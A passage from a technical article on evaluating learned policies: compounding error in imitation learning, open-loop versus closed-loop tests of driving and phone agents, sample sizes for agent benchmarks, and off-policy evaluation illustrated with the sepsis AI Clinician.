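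Their remedy, AggreVaTe, measures the consequences of actions. The learner drives until a randomly chosen step, tries an action and hands control to the expert. The method then records the total penalty over the rest of the run, and training favours actions that lead to low penalties. If an action makes a crash inevitable even with the expert in control, its recorded penalty is very high.

These costs apply only if the expert takes the later steps, so they can mislead a weaker learner. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer one is safe. The expert finishes sooner on the short road, so that road has the lower recorded cost. A learner that can't drive as precisely may take the short road and fall, even though it could have managed the safe one. Similarly, an evaluator who uses an expert's costs to judge a weaker system may approve risks that only the expert can handle.

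### When length makes no difference

The quadratic bound takes the learner's error rate as given, but developers usually want to know how well the learner will perform after training on a certain number of recorded runs. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that, in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound was tight, behaviour cloning would copy the expert perfectly after training on a single run.

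Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid any penalty for length. They count the runs that contain a disagreement instead of the individual disagreements. A learner that agrees with the expert throughout a run loses no reward. If it disagrees anywhere, it loses at most R, the largest total reward a run can earn. Its shortfall is therefore at most R times the share of runs with at least one disagreement. This share is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because both meet the same situations until they first disagree, so recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it.

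Long runs could still make this share large. At an independent error rate of 1%, 63% of 100-step runs contain a disagreement. But a candidate policy like that would also disagree with about 63% of the recordings, so training would reject it. With M candidate policies and n recorded runs, Foster and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ:

shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs, a pass-or-fail outcome (so R = 1) and δ = 5%, the bound is 8 × 17.5 / 10,000 = 0.014. The learner's success rate is then at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000.

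The result depends on several conditions:

- **The candidates include the expert's policy.** If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert at some fixed rate per step, a factor of T can return.
- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step**, as language models do. If it can have a separate rule for each step, ln M grows with T.
- **The total reward has a fixed limit.** If the system can earn a point at every step, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to length, though still not with its square.
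- **The expert always acts the same way in the same situation.** If the expert sometimes varies, the shortfall generally shrinks with the square root of n instead of with n. When every step can earn a point, the number of recordings needed can then grow with T².

Rajaraman and colleagues had proved that in the worst case the loss grows with T² for every learner, even one that can query the expert, as DAgger does. The two results are compatible because the worst case allows a separate rule for every step.

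Foster and colleagues also tested how length affects cloning in a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider. They varied the length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. The learner's shortfall hardly changed with length for the walker and shrank slightly for Beamrider. It grew in a third task, where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy. The size of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of complexity, did grow with length. The learners had the same network design as their experts, so they were capable of representing the expert's policy, which is not guaranteed for a model that copies human programmers.

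### When actions are continuous

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learner that steers 2.31 degrees when the expert steers 2.30 disagrees with the expert. With continuous actions, a learner may disagree with the expert in every run, and then the bound from Foster and colleagues does not rule out even the largest possible loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner's average error can shrink towards zero as the data grows, even if the learner never matches the expert exactly. An evaluator therefore has to consider the size of the errors, which can start small and grow over a run.

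They illustrate this with a system described by a single number, its deviation from the intended path. With a growth rate of 5%, each step multiplies the deviation by either +1.05 or −1.05, and then the policy adds a correction. The recordings don't cover what happens off the path, so the learner can't determine which sign applies. If the policy subtracts 1.05 times the deviation, it removes the deviation when the sign is plus but multiplies it by −2.10 when the sign is minus. If it does nothing, the deviation grows by 5% per step either way, and no fixed multiple does better in both cases. At that rate, a deviation of 1 millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

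The main theorem covers systems that look much safer, because deviations die out both without control and under the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two such systems whose recordings look the same, but copying the expert from one makes the other unstable. The result applies to policies that are smooth, ignore the past and add either no random noise or the same noise in every state. In the worst case, any such policy's error in use exceeds the error achievable on the expert's data by a factor that grows like 1.05^T over T steps, until it reaches a ceiling. If the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the factor grows like 2^T for every method that learns only from recordings, and 2^T exceeds a million after 20 steps.

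In a simulation of the safer-looking construction, the learner's prediction error on held-out expert data fell during training while its error when controlling the system rose. An evaluator who checked only the prediction error would have thought the learner was improving. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system settles unless something keeps pushing it the wrong way.

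There are ways to avoid this exponential growth. In the one-number example, a policy with memory could work out the sign after a single step. In the simulation, policies that committed to several actions at a time avoided it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the expert's control is stabilising and the recordings vary enough to show what happens around the intended path. Continuous actions don't always cause the problem, either. The walking figure in the tests by Foster and colleagues had continuous actions, and its results didn't worsen as runs got longer.

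| Result | Starting point | Main assumptions | Growth of the loss with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Error rate in the expert's situations | At most 1 point lost per step | Up to T² |
| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | Error rate in the learner's situations | A mistake costs at most u if the expert takes over | Up to u × T |
| Foster and colleagues | Number of recorded runs | Learner can match the expert exactly; shared parameters; limited total reward | None |
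| Simchowitz and colleagues | Size of errors in the expert's situations | Continuous actions; unknown system; recordings only | Exponential in the worst case, up to a ceiling |

A coding agent is closer to the setting that Foster and colleagues study, because it picks from a finite set of tokens, uses the same parameters at every step and gets a pass or a fail. A robot arm or a car is closer to the one Simchowitz and colleagues study.

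### What recovery changes

The loss of 37 points is for a system that never recovers from a mistake. If the system instead has a 20% chance of recovering at each step after a mistake, it takes five steps to recover on average. With the same 1% error rate, it loses about 4.6 points over 100 steps and 9.3 over 200, compared with 37 and 114 without recovery, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

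Recovery helps just as much when every step must end up correct. If an agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes before they do damage, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

The number u in DAgger's guarantee describes how well the expert recovers from mistakes, but the system may be much worse at recovering. For example, a human driver can correct a skid that a cloned policy has never seen. To learn how well the system recovers, an evaluator has to observe it after its own mistakes.

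A few irreversible mistakes can also do more harm than many correctable ones. Suppose 1 mistake in 20 ruins the rest of the run and the system recovers from the others as before. The irreversible mistakes then cause more than a third of the lost points in a 100-step run, and more than half in a 200-step run.

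## Testing single steps and testing whole runs

Many evaluations use open-loop tests, which score each step on recorded situations, so the system's actions never change what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions affect the situations that follow, so it has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Open-loop tests take far fewer resources to run, and some rank systems almost as well as closed-loop tests do, but others are nearly useless for ranking.

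### How to run each test

An open-loop test uses recordings of people, or some other trusted expert, doing the task. The evaluator shows the system a recorded situation, asks for the next action and compares it with the expert's. Whatever the system answers, the evaluator moves on to the next recorded situation. The share of matches is the per-step accuracy. In *DigiData*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) test agents that operate phone apps this way. They count two actions as a match if they have the same type and similar details, so two taps match if they land close enough together on the screen.

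In a closed-loop test, the evaluator puts the environment into a known starting state, lets the system act until it finishes or reaches a limit, and judges the outcome. For the phone agents, a person first prepares the app, for example by creating the item the agent has to delete. The person then watches the run, stops any unsafe action, which happened in 0.5% of runs, and decides whether the agent reached its goal. An agent that reaches its goal may still have done harm along the way.

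Once the recordings exist, an open-loop test is fast and easy to repeat. A closed-loop test of one driving model takes hours in the CARLA simulator, according to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Closed-loop tests of phone agents take a lot of human labour. *PersonalAlign* (2026) relies mainly on open-loop tests because many everyday apps won't run on simulated phones, and a person would have to inspect every run on a real one. Closed-loop tests of coding agents mainly take computation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs that used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run.

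### Steering error and driving success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of the two kinds of test in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 models to steer a simulated car from camera images, then compared each model's squared steering error on an expert's recordings with how often it reached its destination when it drove. The strength of the correlation was only 0.39, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, so steering error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success.

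Two of the models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average.

The correlation may be weak partly because of how it was measured. Each success rate came from 25 trials, which leaves an uncertainty of up to 20 points either way. The 0.39 figure also covers only the half of the results with the lowest steering error, and a narrower range of errors usually weakens a correlation. But the choice of test images also mattered a great deal, because the correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added images from two side cameras pointing 30 degrees left and right. These images show roughly what the car would see if it had turned away from the expert's path, so the test covered some of the situations that a model's own steering errors can lead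 to.

### Scoring consequences instead of distance

A planned path can be half a metre from the human driver's and perfectly safe, or 20 centimetres away and over the kerb. A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, therefore scores what a plan would lead to. The model plans the next four seconds from a recorded scene, and a program checks the plan while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The result is called the PDM score:

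PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC measures whether the plan avoids collisions that would be the car's fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. Failing either can reduce the whole score to zero. The other terms are the time left before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). A plan with full marks except for a progress score of 0.8 gets (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or 0.92, but the same plan would get 0 if it took the car over the kerb.

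Wang and colleagues compared published PDM scores for eight driving systems with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

| System | PDM score | Progress (EP) | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
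| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The PDM score puts 25 of the 28 pairs of systems in the right order. With only eight systems, though, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.5 to 0.98.

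Distance from the human path did much worse. For a partly different set of seven systems, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, but recomputing it from the paper's own table gives about −0.14. A useful error measure would be close to −1, because lower error should go with better driving. Leaving out TCP, which had by far the largest error and the worst driving score, changes the correlation to +0.37. None of these figures is reliably different from zero, so the paper's conclusion holds even though its number appears to be wrong. The PDM score correctly ranks the three systems that are in both comparisons (UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt), while displacement error ranks them in reverse order.

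The PDM score's largest ranking error is for SafeDrive, which ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. SafeDrive has the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and Wang and colleagues argue that its caution makes it drive too slowly, which Bench2Drive penalises. This explanation is doubtful because SafeDrive has a higher progress score than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both overtook it. According to the paper, the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores also reports slow driving separately. Chance may have played a part, since a single model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and SafeDrive finished 7 and 9 points behind the two systems that overtook it.

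### Turns that models plan well and drive badly

A good average score can also hide a weakness in a basic skill. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six released driving models on 269 ordinary right-angle turns in three simulators built from recordings of real roads. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores close to a human driver's, and 86–95% of their plans for NAVSIM's recorded turns succeeded. When the same four drove in the simulators, they passed between 9% and 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the closed-loop test had a more lenient pass rule. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%.

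The models mostly failed because of small errors that they didn't correct. When one model, called garage, planned from the human driver's positions inside junctions, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human path in only 2–3% of frames. When it planned from positions it had reached by itself, this rose to 12%. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than two degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3.

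NAVSIM's turns are also easy to pass. In about half of them, the car is already turning when the plan begins, so the model only has to continue the turn. In the rest, a plan that goes straight usually stays on the road for four seconds, and it scores almost as well as one that turns. When Gao and colleagues removed garage's route directions, its NAVSIM score fell by less than half a point, but its closed-loop pass rate fell by 7 to 29 points.

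Closed-loop results don't always carry over between simulators either. A model called WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Five models, including one that Gao and colleagues trained, had a "home" simulator on which their developers had trained them or reported results. They passed an average of 64% of turns there and 36% in the other two. Models with the same overall score can also differ in how many turns they pass, so an evaluator interested in turns has to count them separately. On the simulator HUGSIM, WA-JEPA and garage both scored 0.46, but WA-JEPA passed 68% of its turns and garage passed 51%.

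### Why agents succeed more often than their steps suggest

The driving models did worse in closed loop than their open-loop scores suggested. Phone agents can do much better than their per-step scores suggest. Sun and colleagues tested theirs on 309 goals, such as creating a photo folder and moving a picture into it. Two of their models, with three billion and eight billion parameters, both had a per-step accuracy of 70.7% and completed 44.3% and 42.1% of the goals, respectively.

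Goals in the accompanying training data take a person about nine steps. If every step had to match and errors were independent, the success rate would be 0.707⁹, or about 4%. By the same formula, a 44% success rate would require about 91% of steps to be right. So of the 29 steps in every 100 that didn't match, perhaps 20 did no lasting harm.

A mismatch can be harmless for two main reasons. First, a step that differs from the demonstrator's may still be valid. An agent can often reach the same screen through a menu or a search box, but a single demonstration contains only one of these routes. Second, an agent that opens the wrong screen can go back. *UItron* (2025) found that phone agents consistently scored higher when they acted for themselves than in an open-loop test where any failed step failed the whole task. It attributes the difference to the freedom to explore and recover. The success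 rate would also be higher if errors clustered on the harder goals, and the published figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, work out what per-step accuracy can guarantee when several actions may be right. A match shows that a step was valid, but a mismatch doesn't show that it was wrong. Let M be the per-step accuracy and η (eta) the share of recorded situations in which the agent takes a valid action that the demonstrator didn't. The share of wrong actions is then 1 − M − η. A run has H steps, and a situation is at most C times as common in the agent's own runs as in the recordings. Then:

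success rate ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

The derivation adds up the chance of an error at each step, as in the quadratic bound. Here that chance is at most C × (1 − M − η). Yang and colleagues assume that a run with no wrong actions succeeds.

Consider an agent that takes nine steps with 70.7% accuracy at each step. If another 27% of its actions are valid alternatives and it meets the same mix of situations as the demonstrator (C = 1), it succeeds at least 79% of the time. If only 20% are valid alternatives, the guaranteed success rate falls to 16%. If 27% are valid but some situations come up twice as often as in the recordings (C = 2), the guaranteed rate is 59%. The open-loop test measures neither η nor C, so its accuracy figure alone gives no guarantee. The result also requires that the agent never reaches a situation missing from the recordings, which is unrealistic for most agents.

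Step matching can also distort comparisons between models, because it doesn't count valid actions that differ from the demonstrators'. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, matched the demonstrators on 49.2% of steps and completed 39.2% of goals. The smallest model that Sun and colleagues trained matched them on 67.6% of steps but completed 35.0% of goals. It learned from demonstrations collected in the same way as the test set, so it probably picked up the demonstrators' habits.

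Sun and colleagues also tried LLM judges, language models that take a record of the whole run and output a verdict on whether the agent reached its goal. They compared each method's ranking of the agents with the ranking from human verdicts using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of agent pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Method | What it scores | Correlation with human ranking |
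|---|---|---|
| Per-step accuracy | Steps on recorded situations | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Scout as judge | The agent's own run | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Scout, fine-tuned as judge | The agent's own run | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o as judge | The agent's own run | 0.94 |

If there are no ties, 0.72 means that 86% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.94 means 97%. The judges save human labour, but the agent still has to perform the task. The success rates they estimate also aren't interchangeable with human estimates. The three-billion-parameter model's success rate was 49.8% when GPT-4o judged it and 44.3% when people did.

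Matching is riskier still when the recordings don't come from an expert. Recommender systems, which choose the next film or product to show someone, often learn from records of what an older system showed. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, found that 22 of 24 papers with offline tests scored systems on how well they predicted the user's next choice. This scoring rewards copying the older system and can miss serious failures. For example, a new system that ranks the user's actual choice second and an item nobody has ever seen first will score well, but in use it will show the unseen item, which may be terrible.

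### Tests that fall between the two

Evaluators can fix some of these problems without running a full closed-loop test. *ElderBench* (2026) gives credit for valid alternatives by merging recordings of several people doing the same phone task into a graph. Equivalent screens become a single point, and the actions people took become the links between points. An agent passes if it reaches the end of the graph by any recorded route, but a valid route that nobody recorded still counts as a failure.

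Another problem is that an open-loop test usually gives the system the demonstrator's history instead of its own. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) proposes a semi-online test, which keeps the agent's own reasoning in the history as long as its actions match the reference. When an action doesn't match, the test substitutes the reference step and continues. This makes the history more realistic, but the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

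### How many runs a test needs

A whole run yields one pass or fail, however many steps it contains. If a share p of n independent runs succeed, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 50 runs and an observed success rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. Halving the interval takes four times as many runs, so the margin is 5.5 points with 200 runs and 2.8 with 800. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85%, an evaluator needs about 900 runs of each system, or fewer if both systems attempt the same tasks and the evaluator compares them task by task.

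Detecting rare disasters takes even larger tests. If none of 50 runs ends in disaster, the true rate could still be almost 6%. It takes about 3,000 runs without a disaster to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

Counting steps instead of runs doesn't solve this. Fifty runs of 100 steps contain 5,000 steps, and at 95% accuracy the formula would give an interval of only 0.6 points either way. But the steps in a run share the same task and often the same earlier mistake. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between two steps from the same run and m is the number of steps per run, the effective number of steps is:

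effective steps = total steps / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1, the 5,000 steps are worth about 460 independent ones, and the interval widens to 2 points.

Runs that share a setting also give less information than the same number of independent runs. Gao and colleagues tested seven models, including their own, on 99 turns in the HUGSIM driving simulator. Each model drove every turn from eight starting positions, for a total of 792 drives, but the turns came from only 21 scenes. One model, UniAD, passed 57% of its drives. If the drives had been independent, the confidence interval would have been about 3.5 percentage points either way. Gao and colleagues instead resampled whole scenes, keeping all the drives from a scene together, and got an interval from 42% to 72%, about as wide as 40 independent drives would give. They could distinguish only 4 of the 21 pairs of models.

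Repeating the same tasks reduces a different kind of uncertainty, which comes from variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. The score for a full pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between repeats, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes the model's choice of words least random.

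The standard deviation between repeats was typically about 1.5 points. Each agent therefore needs about 9 repeats on the same problems for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two agents (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 2² ≈ 9). That makes 9,000 runs for the pair, or nearly 4 billion tokens at the average above. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 repeats per agent and about 15 billion tokens in total.

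But repeated runs on the same problems can't show how an agent would do on others. The agent DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. If every problem had been equally hard, those figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The problems evidently differ widely in difficulty, so a new set could produce a noticeably different score. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent will do on new work should generally use extra runs to test new tasks before repeating old ones.

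### When an open-loop test is enough

An open-loop test can replace a closed-loop one if the system will meet situations much like those in the recordings and the evaluator can recognise a right action. Few agents come close to meeting both conditions, but the Hanoi solver met them because each call started from a correct position and a known rule gave the right move.

Single-step tests can replace whole-run tests more safely when comparing versions of one system than when comparing different systems. Wang and colleagues cite work at the self-driving company Waymo which found that, within one family of models, closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell. This relationship did not hold across different designs. Yang and colleagues show that limiting how far training can move an agent from a starting model that learned from demonstrations also limits C and η. Per-step accuracy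 then predicts success more reliably. An agent that has learned to work differently from the demonstrations needs a closed-loop test, even if its per-step accuracy has fallen.

For anything else, the evaluator should first run both tests on several systems of the same kind, check whether the rankings agree, and repeat the check as the systems improve. In the comparison of driving systems, the collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little room to tell good systems from better ones.

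Even without such a check, an open-loop test can catch steps that are wrong in any context, such as a plan that leaves the road or a command that the computer can't read. Developers can run it on every new version and save closed-loop runs for the versions that pass. For published claims about driving, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least one test on real camera recordings and one in a simulator where other road users react. Road users in a recording can't react, and a simulator may not look or behave like a real road.

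## Estimating a policy's results from past records

A closed-loop test requires letting the system act, but a hospital can't safely try an untested treatment policy on patients. Other policies are safe to try but take months or years to produce results. In both cases, an evaluator can estimate the policy's results from records of what a different policy did, such as the treatments doctors chose and what happened to their patients. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) uses "behavioural policy" for the old policy, which produced the records, and "target policy" for the new policy being evaluated.

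Developers routinely test new classifiers on old data. With 10,000 labelled emails, they can score a new spam filter on all of them, even if it disagrees with the old filter about every one, because each label gives the right folder regardless of what either filter did. A record of past decisions, however, shows only the outcome of the actions taken. If a patient received a high dose and died, nobody knows what a low dose would have done, so the record is of little use for judging a policy that would have given a low dose.

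### Reweighting old runs

The standard method, importance sampling, counts each old run more or less heavily depending on how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions:

weight of a run = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ (weight × result)

Π multiplies over all the steps of a run, and Σ adds over the N recorded runs. A run that is three times as likely under the new policy as under the old one counts three times.

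The probability of a run depends on the policy's choices and on how the environment responds to them. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio P_new / P_old, and the evaluator doesn't need to know them. A run that the old policy produces with probability P_old contributes P_old × (P_new / P_old) × result on average, which equals P_new × result. It would contribute the same amount if the new policy were acting, so the estimate is unbiased. The bank that lent to one refused graduate in 20, and counted each of them 20 times, was using the one-step version of this method.

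### How length uses up the records

Suppose the old policy chose each of two actions half the time, and the new policy takes the first action 90% of the time. Each first action in a record multiplies the run's weight by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each second action multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. For one step:

average weight = 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1

average squared weight = 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

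Over T steps the average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows to 1.64^T. A few runs then carry most of the weight, and the rest hardly count. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective runs = N × (average weight)² / average squared weight = N / 1.64^T

The table gives the effective number of runs in 10,000 records for this policy and for two others, one closer to the old policy and one that always takes the first action.

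| Steps | New policy takes the first action 60% of the time | 90% of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,600 | 6,100 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 6,800 | 71 | 10 |
| 20 | 4,600 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

With an effective sample of half a run, the estimate is noisier than the result of trying the new policy once, because the old policy almost never behaves like the new one for 20 steps in a row. The new policy takes the first action at least 18 times in about two-thirds of its runs, while the old policy does so in only about 2 of its 10,000 runs.

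The estimate can also be misleading. A typical old run, with ten of each action, has a weight of about 0.00004, so the estimated success rate will usually be far too low. But a successful run with 20 first actions has a weight of about 127,000. If one such run is among the 10,000 records, it alone raises the estimated success rate by nearly 1,300 percentage points.

Weighted importance sampling prevents such absurd figures by dividing by the total weight instead of by N. The estimate then always lies within the range of the recorded results, but it is biased, and in the extreme case it equals the result of the run with the largest weight. Another variant, per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward only by the actions that came before it. This helps when rewards arrive throughout a run, but not when the only reward comes at the end.

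### Using more of the records

A fitted value estimate avoids multiplying weights altogether. The evaluator trains a function q̂(s, a) to predict the result of taking action a in situation s and then following the new policy. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the function should satisfy:

q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ≈ rₜ + Σₐ π_new(a | sₜ₊₁) × q̂(sₜ₊₁, a)

At the last step only the reward remains to be predicted, so the evaluator can fit that first and work backwards. The estimate is the average prediction at the start of a run for the action the new policy would choose there. No single recorded run has to match the new policy throughout, because the method can combine steps from different runs. In the example, the old policy took the first action about 5,000 times at every step, and the method can use all of those steps. The method assumes that the description of each situation includes everything that affects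 what happens next, and that the function can represent the true values. If either assumption fails, the estimate may be badly wrong and still look precise.

A doubly robust estimate starts from those predictions and uses weights to correct them. For a single step:

estimate = v̂(s) + weight × (r − q̂(s, a))

where v̂(s) is the average prediction under the new policy. Suppose the first action really succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%. The new policy then succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76% of the time. If q̂ wrongly predicts 70% for the first action, the prediction for the policy is only 67%. In the old records, though, the first action does better than predicted by 0.1 on average, comes up half the time and has a weight of 1.8. The correction is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.09, which brings the estimate back to 76%.

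The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. But over a long run, the corrections still need the same multiplied weights. Making the prediction errors ten times smaller cuts the variance about a hundredfold, which in the example allows only about nine more steps. And no function can predict pure chance, such as which of two identical patients will die.

In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), Liu, Tang and colleagues weight situations instead of whole histories. They estimate the ratio of how often the new policy meets each situation in the long run to how often the old one does, and use that ratio as the weight. This avoids a variance that can become infinite in endless runs. Suppose that in the example the situation depends only on the previous action. The new policy is in one situation 90% of the time and the old policy 50%, so that situation's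 weight is 1.8 and the other's is 0.2. Multiplying by the ratio for the current action gives an average squared weight of 1.64², or 2.69, however long the run is. Ten thousand records of any one step are then worth about 3,700 from the new policy.

This method also assumes that the description of the situation is complete and that there is enough data to estimate the weights. It helps little if every history leads to a different situation, which is nearly the case for a language-model agent that reads its whole transcript before each action.

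The methods can give different estimates for the same policy. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) compares them on a sepsis simulator. For one policy, the estimated value was 0.546 with a value-based method, 0.386 with a method based on state weights, and 0.532 with a combination of the two. The value-based estimate varied least over five repeats, but that doesn't show that it was the most accurate.

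### Missing actions and missing reasons

None of these methods can evaluate an action that the old policy never took. Suppose the old policy always chose A, which succeeded 80% of the time, and the new policy would choose an untried action C 90% of the time and A otherwise. The new policy would succeed in 8% of runs if C always fails and in 98% if C always works, but the records would be the same in both cases. Importance sampling has no runs with C to weight, and a value function's estimate for C can only be extrapolated from other actions. A doubly robust method corrects such estimates using their errors on recorded runs, but none of those runs include C. State weights can't make up for situations that only C leads to. The bank that never lends to graduates has the same problem with a single decision.

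A subtler problem arises when the records contain the actions but not the reasons for them. Software can log the exact probability of each choice it makes. Doctors' probabilities have to come from a statistical model of their past behaviour, and *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) warns that the quality of the final estimate depends critically on that model. If doctors respond to something the records leave out, even an unlimited number of records gives the wrong answer. Consider 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill:

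| Patients | Share that doctors treat | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 1,000 mild | 20% | 95% | 90% |

The treatment helps both severe and mild patients, but because doctors mostly treat the severe ones, 67% of treated patients survive, compared with 80% of untreated patients. If the records omit severity, doctors appear to treat half of all patients at random, and importance sampling estimates that 80% would survive if nobody were treated. If the records include severity, each untreated severe patient gets a weight of 5 and each untreated mild patient a weight of 1.25, and the estimate becomes 65%, which is correct. If everybody were treated, 77.5% would survive.

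An evaluator can't detect a missing factor from the records alone but can calculate how much error one might cause in the estimate. When *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation* allowed the probabilities of patients' responses to differ from the recorded ones by up to a factor of four, the combined estimate fell from 0.532 to 0.338.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, blood pressure falls so low that the organs receive too little blood. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and keep adjusting the doses of both. A patient may die weeks after most of these decisions, so the outcome rarely shows whether a single dose was right.

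The AI Clinician, presented in 2018, recommends doses of both. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, which researchers divided into four-hour blocks and sorted into 750 states. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* puts the whole analysis at 96,000 US patients and reports that the system's decision matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. Doctors had treated these patients without the system's advice, so "beat" could only mean a better estimated result. Mortality was also significantly lower when doctors' doses had matched the system's, which *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* took as a sign that such dosing exceeds a clinician's lifetime experience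 "by many-fold".

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) show why this kind of evidence is weak. They trained their own policies on records of sepsis patients from the same Boston database, using four-hour blocks and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Their results concern the evaluation methods, not the AI Clinician's recommendations.

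In Gottesman and colleagues' test data, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 patients had received exactly the treatments the learned policy recommended. These patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, so they weren't typical. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients. The learned policy was also unstable. When the researchers sorted patients into 100 states from a different random starting point, the new policy agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

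The estimates of the learned policy's value were no more reliable. On a scale from −100 to +100, where later results count for less, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, which matches the 21% of patients who died. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the scale. A model of how patients' conditions change gave the learned policy about 70, a score it could reach only if nobody died and patients left intensive care in about half the usual time. A weighted doubly robust estimate also favoured the learned policy over the doctors' policy, but it relied on the same optimistic model. Weighted per-decision importance sampling, which doesn't use the model, showed no lead for the learned policy and ranked a policy of never treating anyone best. The only records that matched that policy came from patients whom doctors had seen no need to treat, most of whom were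 at low risk.

Lower mortality among patients who happened to receive the AI Clinician's doses is poor evidence that those doses would save others. Gottesman and colleagues also tested this by plotting mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the doctor gave. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, as it would be if the learned policy were good, but policies that treated nobody or picked doses at random produced the same U-shaped curve. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were so small that the curves mainly reflected this.

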